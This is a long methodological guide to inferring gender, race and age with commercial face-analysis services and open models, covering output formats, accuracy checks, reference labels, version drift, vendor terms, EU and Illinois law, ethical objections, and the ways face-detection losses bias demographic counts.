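# Inferring gender and race in large image collections with commercial face-analysis services

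## What a face-analysis service returns

Face analysis automatically assigns attributes such as gender, race or age to a face in a photograph. Companies that sell it as an online service include the Chinese firm Megvii, which makes Face++, and Amazon, which sells Rekognition through its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A researcher writes a short program that sends each photograph in a collection to the service. For each face, the service returns a few words and numbers, such as "Female", 93.4 and an age range of 27 to 37. The researcher can then count the women and men in the collection or track how their proportions change from year to year.

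Researchers use face-analysis services because photographs seldom come with facts about the people in them. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) studied the demographics of the people who push topics onto Twitter's list of trends. Twitter profiles offered little more than a name, a short description and a picture. An earlier study had found no proper name for 66% of its users, and the team could find an age in only 0.2% of the descriptions, so they used Face++ to infer gender, race and age from the pictures of about 1.7 million users. Three annotators per picture would have had to make about five million judgments. Jung, An and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools for Inferring Gender*, listed a price for Face++ of a hundredth of a cent per image. At that price, labeling the pictures with Face++ would have cost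 about $170.

Researchers have also used the method well beyond Twitter. According to *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), Haim and Jungblut ran Face++ on more than 13,000 pictures of politicians to compare how politicians present themselves with how the news presents them. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examines the faces in a vast collection of captioned web images, using two freely available models, FairFace and DeepFace, instead of a commercial service.

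### From photograph to label

A face-analysis service starts with face detection, which determines whether an image contains a face (AWS, 2018) and where it is. For each face it detects, the service returns a rectangle around the face, called the bounding box, and a score for how likely the box is to contain a face. The detector can miss a face or draw a box around something else, such as a patch of wall. If it detects all seven faces in a photograph of seven people, it returns seven boxes and seven sets of results. According to AWS's *DetectFaces*, Rekognition covers up to the 100 largest faces in an image.

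The next step, face analysis, yields a gender or a race. It relies on a classifier, a program that has learned from many labelled examples which visual patterns go with which category. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) describes this training data as large sets of images that humans have labelled for particular characteristics. Given a new face, a gender classifier computes a number for each of its categories, and the category with the largest number becomes the label.

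Most services don't show customers the scores for both genders, but Scheuerman and colleagues found two that do. Kairos scored one face 0.99999 for male and 0.00001 for female, which add up to 1. Clarifai's scores for a picture of a young woman standing next to a statue were almost equal, at 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A program that reads only the label would still record "female" for this picture, as it would for a face that scored 0.99 for female.

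Face recognition is a different operation, which matches a face to an identity and isn't needed to count the women in a collection. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes how Rekognition does this. The software finds the face, crops and straightens it, and converts the crop into a "face vector", a list of numbers that represents the face image. It then compares this vector with those of other faces and returns a similarity score for each pair.

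The literature uses these terms loosely, however. Chakraborty and colleagues call Face++ a face recognition platform, and Jung and colleagues use "face recognition tools" in their title, although both papers are about detection and analysis. The Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF (2019) wrote a note to journalists about the same mix-up. The safest way to tell what an older study did is to check what the service returned. A gender or an age means analysis, while a name or a similarity score means recognition.

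### The reply, field by field

The reply is a plain-text list of named fields, each with a value. For the woman at the bus stop, it might contain the following invented values.

| Field | Value | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Box | left 0.40, top 0.20, width 0.25, height 0.35 | Place and size of the face, as shares of the image's width and height |
| Face confidence | 99.9 | Score for "this box holds a face" |
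| Gender | Female | The label |
| Gender confidence | 93.4 | Score for "Female" |
| Age, as a range | 27 to 37 | Lowest and highest estimated age |
| Age, as a number | 31, error range 6 | One estimate and its margin |
| Race | Asian | The label, from a short fixed list |
| Race confidence | 84.0 | Score for "Asian" |

The values for the box's left edge and width are fractions of the image width. In an image 800 pixels wide, a left value of 0.40 puts the edge at pixel 320, and a width of 0.25 makes the box 200 pixels wide.

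The table mixes two formats. Rekognition's reply has the box, both scores, the gender and the age range, but no field for race. The sample in AWS's *detect-faces* shows a face with a face confidence of 100, the gender "Male" at 99.57 and an age between 32 and 48. It also includes the position of the eyes and mouth, the tilt of the head, the sharpness and brightness of the face, and predictions about beards, glasses and smiles. Rekognition returns gender and age only on request. By default it returns the box, face confidence, landmarks, pose and image quality, which are enough to count faces but not to break the count down by gender or age.

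The race rows and the single age follow Face++ as Chakraborty and colleagues used it on profiles from 2016. It returned a gender (*Male* or *Female*) and a race (*White*, *Black* or *Asian*), each with a confidence score, and an age with an error range. Over the whole Twitter collection, the confidence scores averaged 95 for gender and 86 for race, and the error range for age averaged six and a half years. An old client script, *R/faceplusplus.R* (2019), includes "gender,age,race" among the attributes it requests from version 2 of the Face++ interface.

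Anyone repeating such a study will find that the output has changed. Face++ announced version 3 of its detection interface in June 2018. In 2019, Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten services and found that Face++ and Microsoft gave a gender label with no score. Race is also no longer among the attributes listed in Face++'s *Face Attributes*.

Rekognition gives two different fields the same name, "Confidence". One applies to the face as a whole, and AWS's *FaceDetail* defines it as the confidence that the box holds a face and "not a different object such as a tree". The other is inside the gender field and gives the confidence in the label "Male" or "Female". A sharp, frontal portrait of someone whose gender is hard to read can score 100 on the first and 55 on the second. Filtering on the first field to remove doubtful gender labels will therefore remove almost nothing,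 and the program will give no error message.

Score formats also differ between companies. Tencent Cloud's *Face attribute information* describes a single gender score from 0 to 100, where 0 to 49 means female, 50 and above means male, and confidence rises towards either end. Keeping only scores above 90, which is sensible for Rekognition, would here keep the faces most confidently labelled male and discard every face labelled female. Jung and colleagues found that IBM's service, since withdrawn but still relevant to old data, returned a gender score of 0.0 and the label "woman" for several images, even though it had found the face and estimated an age. They counted those labels as errors.

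### One hundred faces

In another invented example, a researcher draws 100 faces from a collection and finds out, independently of the service, that 60 belong to men and 40 to women. These answers are the reference labels, against which the researcher checks the service's labels. A confusion matrix is a table that compares the two by showing how often the service gives each label to faces in each true category.

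| | Service: Male | Service: Female | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: man | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Reference: woman | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference. Here the service labels 57 men and 34 women correctly out of 100 people, so its accuracy is 91%. The overall figure does not show that the service mislabels women more often, at 6 of 40 (15%) compared with 3 of 60 men (5%).

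The base rate is the true share of a category in the collection, here 40% for women. The service labels 37% of the collection as women. It mislabels six women and three men, but its count of women is off by only three because the errors partly cancel.

These results change with the proportion of women in the collection, even when the classifier stays the same. In a collection of 180 men's faces and 20 women's, with the same error rates of 5% for men and 15% for women, the service labels 9 of the men's faces and 17 of the women's "Female". Accuracy rises to 94%, but the service labels 13% of the faces "Female" when only 10% are women's, and more than a third of the faces with that label are men's. An accuracy figure from one collection therefore does not carry over to another with a different mix of people.

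Researchers can use the confidence score to discard the weakest labels. The cut-off is called the threshold, and the share of faces that still have a label afterwards is the coverage. If 12 of 100 faces have gender scores below 80, a threshold of 80 leaves a coverage of 88%. If the scores are well calibrated, labels with a score of 90 are right 90% of the time, but researchers can only check this by comparing the labels with reference labels. Scheuerman and colleagues never saw a score below 0.5 for the gender a service had chosen, so in a choice between two categories, a score of 0.5, or 50 out of 100, amounts to a guess.

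### Where the reference labels come from

Everything in the matrix depends on the reference labels, and researchers get them from three places.

Self-report means that people state their own gender or race. Scheuerman and colleagues collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. A hashtag is a loose form of self-report, because the post may show somebody else. But users choose the hashtags themselves, and some, such as #agender, name genders that a service with only two categories cannot return.

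Public records can provide a check on a service's results for people with public biographies. Jung and colleagues took 100 celebrities from a website of famous birthdays, balanced them by race and age, and checked the details against other sources. They also used about 52,000 photographs from IMDb-Wiki, an existing dataset that includes birth dates and the year of each picture, to calculate ages. IMDb-Wiki has no race labels, so they could test race only on the 100 celebrities. The celebrity photographs were clear headshots, and the team acknowledged that picture quality might explain how well Face++ did on them.

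For ordinary users without a biography, researchers have annotators label the picture. Jung and colleagues gave each of 1,000 Twitter profile images to three paid workers and kept only those on which all three agreed, which left 592 images labeled for gender and 165 for age. Some of the excluded images showed no face or several faces. Others were excluded because the workers disagreed, and a classifier is also most likely to get those faces wrong, so testing it only on the images that were kept overstates its accuracy.

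Chakraborty and colleagues took the majority view of three volunteers on 100 images and reported how far the volunteers agreed, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The volunteers scored 1.0 for gender, 0.865 for race and 0.58 for age group. Because they disagreed this much about age from the photographs, the reference labels for age are partly guesses.

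Annotators can record only perceived gender and race, that is, how an observer classifies a person from an image. *FACET* (2023), a set of images for testing computer-vision systems, describes its labels as "perceived or apparent" attributes and draws its annotators from six regions of the world. But *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, found that the documentation of face datasets rarely explains how the compilers chose their gender and race categories, which makes the labels seem more objective than they are.

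A classifier trained on annotators' labels learns to reproduce their judgements of perceived gender and perceived race. AWS states that Rekognition predicts a binary gender from the physical appearance of a face and that customers should not use it to determine anyone's gender identity. Its example is a male actor in a long wig and earrings, whom the service might label female. That label would be an error when checked against a public record, but it may well count as correct when checked against the judgements of three annotators who have seen only the photograph.

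---

**Correction to two sentences in "The reply, field by field".** The last paragraph there contains a garbled clause about IBM and a muddled range for Tencent Cloud. They should read:

- "Tencent Cloud describes a single gender number from 0 to 100, where 0 to 49 means female, 50 to 100 means male, and confidence rises towards either end."
- "Jung and colleagues ran into another oddity with IBM's service: for several images it returned a gender score of 0.0 and the label "woman", even though it had found the face and estimated an age."

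## Choosing a service and checking that its use is allowed

Researchers ran most of the published tests of Face++ and its rivals between 2016 and 2021, and companies have since withdrawn several of the labels tested. Anyone starting a study now has to check what each company still sells, and then whether its terms and the law allow the planned use.

### Which labels companies still offer

Race was the first label that commercial services withdrew. By 2019 most providers had stopped offering a race classifier, according to *FairFace* (2019), which introduced the freely available classifier of the same name. Kairos closed an app that sorted selfies into Black, White, Asian, Hispanic and "Other", although more than ten million people had uploaded pictures to it. The company explained in *Karios retires diversity recognition app* that the app would give some users an inaccurate and possibly offensive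 answer. The notice covers only the app, not what Kairos's paid interface returned afterwards.

In December 2025, the Face++ page of face attributes no longer listed race, and there seems to be no public date or reason for the change. The Face++ news page has notices from September 2017 to March 2026, some on matters as small as a new payment method, but no headline mentions race. Because the attributes page is not a technical reference, the surest way to learn what the interface returns today is a test call with a single photograph.

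Clarifai retired its combined demographics model on 16 October 2020 and replaced it with separate models for age, race and gender, citing the risk of race bias in its own models (*Other Previous Completed Changes*).

Companies began withdrawing gender labels in 2020, when Google removed tags such as "man" and "woman" from its image-tagging service because, it said, appearance alone does not reveal a person's gender. In 2022 Microsoft announced that new customers could no longer get predictions of gender, age, emotion, smile, facial hair, hair or makeup, and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. It argued that people could use such predictions to stereotype others, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* now lists gender and emotion as retired but age as "limited", which means that a customer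 with a responsible use for it can write to the company to request access.

The table shows what the companies' own pages list, with each page's date. It includes two services not yet mentioned in this section. Tencent Cloud's *DetectFaceAttributes* (2026) describes the Chinese company's current interface, and SkyBiometry is a smaller provider whose documentation still has a field for ethnicity.

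| Service | Gender | Age | Race | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Face++, December 2025 |
| Amazon Rekognition | Yes, with a score | A range | Not listed | AWS, September 2026 |
| Tencent Cloud | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Tencent Cloud, May 2026 |
| Microsoft Face | Retired | On request | Not listed | Microsoft, April 2026 |
| Clarifai | Separate model | Separate model | Separate model | Clarifai, October 2020 |
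| SkyBiometry | Yes | One estimate | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Hispanic | SkyBiometry, undated |

The rows for Clarifai and SkyBiometry have the weakest evidence, because neither a notice from 2020 nor an undated list of fields proves that a model still works. They are also the only rows with a race label, so a researcher who needs race from a commercial service has very few options and should test them before designing a study around one.

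For *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) needed only gender and age predictions. They wanted a service that provided both, offered some free calls, and didn't keep images for other purposes, or at least deleted them when the customer closed the account. They rejected Face++ and MegaMatcher for keeping images indefinitely, Cognitec's FaceVACS for charging for every operation, Microsoft because it no longer offered gender, and IBM because it had withdrawn its product. This left Clarifai and Rekognition.

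In January 2026 Face++ capped free use at 500 face-detection calls and 100 face-analysis calls a month. At that rate, detecting faces in the 13,000 pictures of politicians in Haim and Jungblut's study would take 26 months. Group photographs use up the quota faster, because the detection call returns attributes for only the five largest faces and each analysis call covers up to five more. A photograph of 12 people needs one detection call and two analysis calls. Payment may also be awkward for a university outside China, because in March 2026 Face++ stopped accepting PayPal and recommended Alipay or, for business customers, bank transfer.

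### Running an open model instead

Researchers can instead download a classifier and run it on their own computers. FairFace and DeepFace both return gender, race and age, cost nothing per image and don't require sending photographs to a company. Researchers can also keep a copy of the exact model, which customers of Face++ or Amazon can't do.

The choice between open models matters as much as the choice between companies. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, tested three open classifiers on 739 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a set of research photographs. FairFace gave the right gender for 97% of them, InsightFace for 87% and DeepFace for 81%. The comparison has no race result for InsightFace. Posed portraits are easy to classify, so the gap between the models is more informative than the 97%.

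Open models also differ in their racial categories. To compare FairFace with DeepFace, *Unmasking LAION-5B* had to merge FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups into a single "Asian" category, because DeepFace does not separate them. A researcher who needs the distinction has to choose a model that includes both groups before labelling anything, since no later step can recover it.

### When the model behind the service changes

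A commercial service runs on the company's computers, and the company can replace the model at any time. Someone who repeats a study with the same photographs and program may therefore get different labels, a problem known as version drift.

Clarifai changed its service in several ways within two years, according to its changelog. In February 2020 the company announced that it would return age, gender and "multicultural appearance" in one list instead of three, so an old program would look for fields that no longer existed. In October it retired the demographics model. In January 2022 it changed the model identifiers in its replies.

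A missing field makes a program fail, so the researcher notices. A new model behind an unchanged interface is more dangerous because the replies look the same as before. Suppose a researcher has labelled a magazine's photographs every year since 2018, and women make up 40% of the faces each year. The service mislabels 5% of men and 15% of women, as in the earlier invented example, so it labels 37% of the faces "Female". In 2021 the company installs a better model that mislabels only 5% of women, while the error rate for men stays the same. The share of "Female" labels rises to 41%, and the researcher wrongly reports that the magazine has begun to show more women.

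Relabelling the whole collection in one run removes the false trend. If new photographs keep arriving, the researcher can set aside a few hundred with reference labels and resubmit them with every batch. Any change in the labels the service gives them suggests that the service has changed.

Without such a check, the change is hard to detect. The response AWS documents for each face has no field for the model version. The version in the documentation's links, 2016-06-27, identifies the interface, not the classifier behind it. General-purpose AI models that accept images have the same weakness when a researcher uses them through their maker's servers, because the maker can also update or retire them.

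A researcher can't prevent drift but can leave enough of a trail for others to understand the results. The minimum is:

- the date of every call
- the version of the interface and of the client software, and the model's identifier if the service gives one
- the attributes and settings in the request
- the complete reply for every photograph, including scores for faces that the study later discards
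- a checksum for each image file (a short code computed from its contents), so that others can confirm they have the same files
- a copy of the documentation and terms as they stood on the day.

Documentation is the easiest thing to forget to save. Rondina and colleagues cite a copy of Clarifai's documentation that the Internet Archive saved on 30 November 2021, so readers can see what the company promised at about the time of the tests. For an open model, a copy of the code and the trained model file serves most of the same purpose.

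### What a Face++ customer agrees to

Keeping the complete replies can break the contract. Under Face++'s *Service Agreement for Developer*, as it stood in July 2026, a customer who stops using the service must immediately delete all data obtained from it, including backups. The agreement also makes Megvii the owner of the service's results. A team that publishes its raw replies so that others can check them, or keeps them after closing its account, may therefore be breaking the agreement. It would be safer to get Megvii's written permission first.

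Megvii's agreement requires that, before sending an image, customers explain the purpose, scope and method of the processing to each person pictured and obtain their explicit consent. Megvii can ask for documents that prove this consent. Customers must also obtain their users' permission for Megvii to store the data and use it in its own research to improve its algorithms and products.

A researcher could collect such consent from 200 volunteers, but not from the 1.7 million Twitter users in Chakraborty and colleagues' study or the strangers in a collection of news photographs. Under the agreement, a customer who sends pictures without consent bears all the liability.

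The *Face⁺⁺ Personal Information and Privacy Protection Policy* (2020) is more lenient. According to the policy, Megvii deletes or anonymises the images and results as soon as possible after processing. The policy also lists exceptions to the need for consent. One is for academic institutions that need the data for research or statistics in the public interest, provided that they remove identifying details before passing on the results. Another is for material from lawful public sources, such as news reports and public datasets, so a researcher with a newspaper archive might reasonably think their use is covered.

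But the service agreement states that it prevails over other rules Megvii publishes for the platform. So this stricter document is safer to follow on both consent and storage, which fits Rondina and colleagues' decision to reject Face++ because it keeps images.

According to its privacy policy, Megvii has servers in China and Canada and lets the customer choose between them, so photographs from anywhere else cross a border. The policy also requires the customer to get consent from a parent or guardian for children under 14. Almost any large collection of web images contains children, and the researcher can't screen them out by age without first estimating everybody's age.

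### The European Union's ban on inferring race

In the European Union, labelling a person's face by race can itself be illegal. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some practices outright since February 2025. Point (g) of the European Union's *Article 5* (2024) bans systems that "categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data means data that technical processing derives from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, and facial images are the standard example. Gender and age are not on the list, so an ordinary Rekognition reply doesn't fall under this ban.

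Race labels might. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a data-protection think tank, breaks the ban down into five conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises individuals.
4. It does so from their biometric data.
5. It infers one of the listed characteristics.

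A researcher who runs a race classifier over a folder of portraits appears to meet all five conditions of the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban doesn't apply when a system categorises a whole group without singling out individuals, and gives demographic analysis as an example. But publishing only totals may not be enough, because a program built on FairFace or DeepFace assigns a race to each face before adding up the results.

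The researcher's best protection is an exception in the same clause for "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". On a plain reading, this describes the work quite well. The European Commission's guidelines, as the Future of Privacy Forum summarises them, give the example of labelling data so that a recruitment algorithm doesn't disadvantage people from certain ethnic groups. However, a collection scraped from a website against its terms may not count as "lawfully acquired". The examples in the guidelines concern better training data, medical diagnosis and police work, and none involves social research such as counting faces in newspapers. The guidelines also don't bind the courts. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret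 the ban authoritatively.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act's research exemption covers only systems built and put into use purely for scientific research and development. Rekognition and Face++ do not qualify, since companies also sell them for other purposes. A classifier that a university team trains for its own study would probably qualify. It is less clear whether FairFace does, because researchers built it but anyone can download it for other uses.

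In July 2026, the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and leaves the clause on race unchanged. The regulation also adds Article 4a, which allows companies and organisations that build or use AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as race, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

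Article 4a could help someone who audits a hiring system, but it does not apply to research on magazine covers. It also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties, which seems to rule out any commercial service that receives the data. An open model run on the auditor's own machine therefore seems the better choice.

A system that infers race but falls outside the ban still counts as "high-risk" under the Commission's guidelines, so further obligations apply. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary of the amendments by the law firm Orrick, reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028.

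The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. It prohibits processing data on race or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with a basis in EU or national law. An exception under one law doesn't carry over to the other, so a European team needs to check that its use is allowed under both. At a university, the data-protection officer is the obvious person to ask before sending any images to the service.

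### Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has caused more litigation over face data than any other US state law. It requires private entities to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before collecting a "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue a company that violates their rights under the Act, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The Act does not count photographs as biometric identifiers, but courts have allowed claims over face scans that companies made from photographs.

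It is less clear whether a gender label involves such a scan. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Act doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. That reasoning would favour a service that detects a face, estimates gender and stores nothing, but it would help less if the service also computed a face vector for matching. The Act doesn't apply to state and local government agencies, so a public university is more likely to be exempt than a start-up or a newspaper.

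### The objection to making the labels at all

Some critics hold that nobody should make these labels, even where the terms and the law allow it. They argue partly that a program can't determine gender from a photograph, which shows only how a person looks. Google acted on this view in 2020, when its Cloud Vision service stopped labeling people as men or women. Race raises a similar problem. Kairos's chief executive, Brian Brackeen, admitted that the company's five categories did not fully represent the diversity of culture and race, though he thought most users got an accurate result.

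The other part is how the tools are used outside research, and the history of Megvii, which owns Face++, is uncomfortable. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), an investigation by the video-surveillance industry publication IPVM, describes a confidential test report that its reporters found on a Huawei website. The report, dated 8 January 2018, covers a test of Megvii's face recognition software on Huawei's equipment. The functions that the software "passed" included a "Uyghur alert", named after the mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers, and determining "ethnicity" as part of "face attribute analysis".

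Huawei replied that the report was simply a test and had not led to any real-world application. Megvii said that it doesn't design its products to target or label ethnic groups, but it wouldn't discuss the document on the record. The United States had already sanctioned Megvii in October 2019 over its alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs.

Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities* adds that the system could analyse pedestrians for ethnicity, sex and age. Face++ offered researchers the same three attributes at about the same time. Nobody has shown that the research interface and the surveillance product shared a model. But researchers who paid Face++ for race labels were customers of a company that was also testing ethnicity detection for video surveillance, and most probably didn't know it.

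Alibaba is a similar case. According to Radio Free Asia's *Alibaba Cloud Services Offered Racial Profiling of Uyghurs to Commercial Clients*, the company removed a feature for detecting "ethnic minority" faces from its website soon after reporters asked about it. The feature never appeared in Alibaba's English-language services.

The reply to this objection is that nobody can measure discrimination or under-representation without labels. To find out whether a newspaper shows fewer women than men, an editor has to classify the people in its pictures somehow. An auditor has to do the same to find out whether a face-analysis service fails more often on darker-skinned women, as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found with several commercial gender classifiers in 2018. EU lawmakers accepted this argument in the 2026 amendments, which describe bias detection as "a substantial public interest".

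The reply is strongest when appearance is what is being studied. An employer who turns down applicants because they look Black acts on perceived race, as does a picture editor who chooses a photo because the person in it looks white. Perceived race and gender are the right quantities for studies of such behaviour, so the complaint that they differ from identity is much weaker there. The reply is less convincing for a claim such as "12% of these users are Black", which most readers will take as a statement about the users' identity.

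It is also a better defence of measuring gender and race than of using software to do it. To estimate a single proportion in a large collection, people can label a random sample of 1,000 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. With three annotators per picture, that takes 3,000 judgements, compared with the five million that Chakraborty and colleagues would have needed for their whole collection, and no photographs have to be sent to Megvii. Automation is easier to justify when a study compares many small groups, such as the people behind each of hundreds of trending topics, because a sample of 1,000 would leave only a handful of pictures in each. Even then, researchers can avoid paying a surveillance company by running an open model on their own computers, although this doesn't answer the objection that the categories themselves are wrong.

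## Getting from images to usable faces

Researchers lose much of a collection before a service labels anybody. Some accounts have no picture, many pictures show no face, and the service misses some of the faces that are there. Any of these losses can shift the final proportions of women and men, even if every label is right.

### What to count

Before submitting pictures, a researcher has to decide whether to count faces, images or people. Suppose a sports page prints a team photograph of 11 men and two portraits of the same woman. Women make up 2 of the 13 faces (15%), appear in 2 of the 3 images (67%) and are 1 of the 12 people (8%).

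A study of how visible women are in a newspaper can count either faces or images, as long as it uses the same unit throughout. A study of social media users must count people, with one label per account. Many Twitter studies therefore discard group photographs, because the service cannot identify which face belongs to the account holder.

The unit also determines how to handle duplicates. If forty newspapers print the same agency photograph, a study of what readers see should count it forty times, and a study of what agencies offer should count it once. Checksums find identical files but miss resized copies. A perceptual hash, a code computed from the coarse pattern of light and dark in an image, catches most of those. Identifying the same person in different photographs takes captions or face recognition, and face recognition brings back the legal questions about face vectors.

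### Settings that change the count

Some services return fewer faces than they find. Tencent Cloud's detection interface returns only the largest face in an image unless the customer asks for more. Google returns up to ten results by default, according to its *Detect faces*, and Amazon Rekognition returns up to 100 faces. If each detector found everyone in a photograph of 12 people, a program using the defaults would count one face with Tencent, ten with Google and 12 with Amazon.

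Small faces cause a similar problem. Tencent's default minimum is 34 pixels in height and width. In an image 800 pixels wide, a spectator's face that takes up 3% of the width is 24 pixels across, which is below that limit, but other detectors may include it. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, used the FairFace software to classify gender and age and noted that it picked up unwanted faces in the background. It is safer to request every face, save the box sizes and apply one minimum size to the whole collection.

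When a picture shows several people, some researchers may keep the largest face instead of discarding the picture. Microsoft's service makes this easy because it lists faces from largest to smallest. The rule works reasonably well for a portrait with passers-by, but in a selfie with a friend the largest face belongs to whoever stood closer to the camera.

### How many accounts drop out

Messias, Vikatos and Benevenuto (2017), in *White, Man, and Highly Followed*, studied whether gender and race affect how many followers people have on Twitter. They collected tweets from July to September 2016 and used time zones and stated locations to identify 6,286,477 users who were probably in the United States. When they retrieved the profile pictures in December, they had to drop 4,317,834 users (69%) who had no picture or had changed it since the tweets were collected. A new picture gets a new web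 address, so the old link no longer worked. Face++ found exactly one face for 1,670,863 of the remaining 1,968,643 users, or 27% of the original 6,286,477.

The paper gives one figure for missing and changed pictures together, but only the losses from changed pictures were avoidable. A program that downloads each picture on the day it collects the tweet loses almost none to later changes. Chakraborty and colleagues, who used the same data, mention about 4 million users with valid picture links. The two accounts are consistent if about 2.3 million users had no picture of their own and another 2 million changed theirs before December. In that case, the study lost more users to the delay than it finally kept.

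Other studies lost even larger shares of their accounts. *#greysanatomy vs. #yankees* (An and Weber, 2016) began with Twitter users in New York. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (Lima, Reis and colleagues, 2018) studied Gab, a social network that barely moderates its posts.

| Study | Accounts at the start | Pictures available | Accounts with a usable face | Share of accounts | Share of pictures |
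|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messias and colleagues | 6,286,477 | 1,968,643 | 1,670,863 | 27% | 85% |
| An and Weber | 2,277,456 | about 770,000 | 377,410 | 17% | 49% |
| Lima and colleagues | 171,920 | 82,215 | 35,493 | 21% | 43% |

The 770,000 is an estimate, worked back from An and Weber's statement that Face++ found a face in 49% of the pictures. They lost another 31,360 users whose accounts had disappeared or become private by the time they collected the tweets.

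The 85% in the first row is hard to explain. It is about twice the rate on Gab, even though Messias and colleagues accepted only pictures with exactly one face. People who keep the same picture for months may be more likely to use a portrait, but we can't check this from the published counts.

### What the discarded pictures show

In *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*, Jung, An and colleagues (2017) ran 10,309 Twitter profile pictures through Face++ and then manually inspected thousands of them. The pictures came from people who had retweeted or replied to a large media company. Face++ found at least one face in 3,566 pictures (34.6%) and exactly one in 3,177 (30.8%).

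By the time of the manual check, 775 of the 3,177 users had changed their picture. Of the remaining 2,402 pictures, 2,039 showed a single person who could plausibly be the account holder. The paper gives this as 80%, but the counts work out to 85%. Another 180 showed several people, of whom Face++ had detected only one. A further 121 showed figures such as Superman, and the other 62 were mostly celebrities and memes. Keeping only pictures with exactly one detected face therefore does not guarantee that each picture shows one person, or that the person is the account holder.

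The team also checked 2,488 of the 6,743 pictures in which Face++ had found no face. Of these, 688 (28%) most likely showed the user. The most common reason for the miss was that only half the face was visible (250 pictures), followed by glasses (121) and sunglasses (85). Another 50 faces were very small, and 36 people had their backs to the camera. The team found no obvious reason for the miss in 59 pictures with a complete, recognisable face.

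If the checked pictures were typical, about 2,700 of the pictures with one detected face showed a plausible account holder, and Face++ missed about 1,900 more, or about two in five of the users who had posted a picture of themselves. Some of the missed pictures, such as those taken from behind, would have been no use to any classifier. Others showed people in sunglasses or from the side, and these users may differ in gender and race from those who face the camera.

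### How the services compare

Jung and colleagues compared four services in 2018. All four found a face in at least 98 of the 100 celebrity headshots. The 52,478 photographs from IMDb-Wiki were much harder, because some were grey-scale or oddly shaped, or showed several faces.

| Images | Face++ | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrity headshots | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
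| 52,478 IMDb-Wiki photographs | 62.4% | 79.7% | 76.8% | 71.2% | 52.7% |
| 373 Twitter pictures with gender labels | 100% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 80.4% |

The paper's text describes Face++'s 62.4% as the highest score on the noisy photographs, but its table shows that this was the lowest of the four detectors' scores. A reader who relied on the text would pick the worst of them for a messy archive.

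The perfect score for Face++ on Twitter pictures also calls for caution. The team had reference labels for gender on 592 pictures but tested only 373 of them, without explaining how it chose them. If it kept only pictures in which Face++ had already found a face, the score had to be 100%. That would also explain the contrast with the 2017 study, in which Face++ missed many faces.

The four services' errors overlap a great deal on IMDb-Wiki, although Jung and colleagues concluded that they do not. If the services had missed faces independently, all four would have succeeded on only about 27% of the photographs (0.624 × 0.797 × 0.768 × 0.712), and the actual figure is nearly twice that. Some photographs are hard for every detector. Using more than one service, as they recommended, still helps, since IBM found a face in at least 17% of the photographs where Face++ found none. These rates are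 from 2018, so they are a better guide to the size of the differences than to which service to use now.

The paper also checked gender only on the faces each service found, so a service that misses difficult faces gets an easier test.

### How losses distort the totals

Suppose half of 10,000 account holders are women, and 35% of the women but only 25% of the men have a usable picture. The researcher ends up with 1,750 women and 1,250 men, and a perfect classifier reports that 58% of the users are women. In general, if the true share of women is p, and a and b are the shares of women and men with a usable face, then

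observed share of women = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The result is correct when a and b are equal, however small they are. A study that keeps 27% of its users may therefore be accurate, while one that keeps 80% may be badly wrong because it lost more of one group than the other. Whether the losses differ between the groups can't be determined from the kept pictures alone.

Lima and colleagues reported that 67.2% of the Gab users with a usable face were men and concluded that most Gab users are male. But 136,427 of the 171,920 users had no label. Even if Face++ labelled everyone else correctly, the share of men among all users could be anywhere from 14%, if all the unlabelled users were women, to 93%, if they were all men. Neither extreme is believable. The conclusion would be wrong if fewer than 46% of the unlabelled users were men. It is probably right, but the 67.2% describes only the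 fifth of users who had a usable face.

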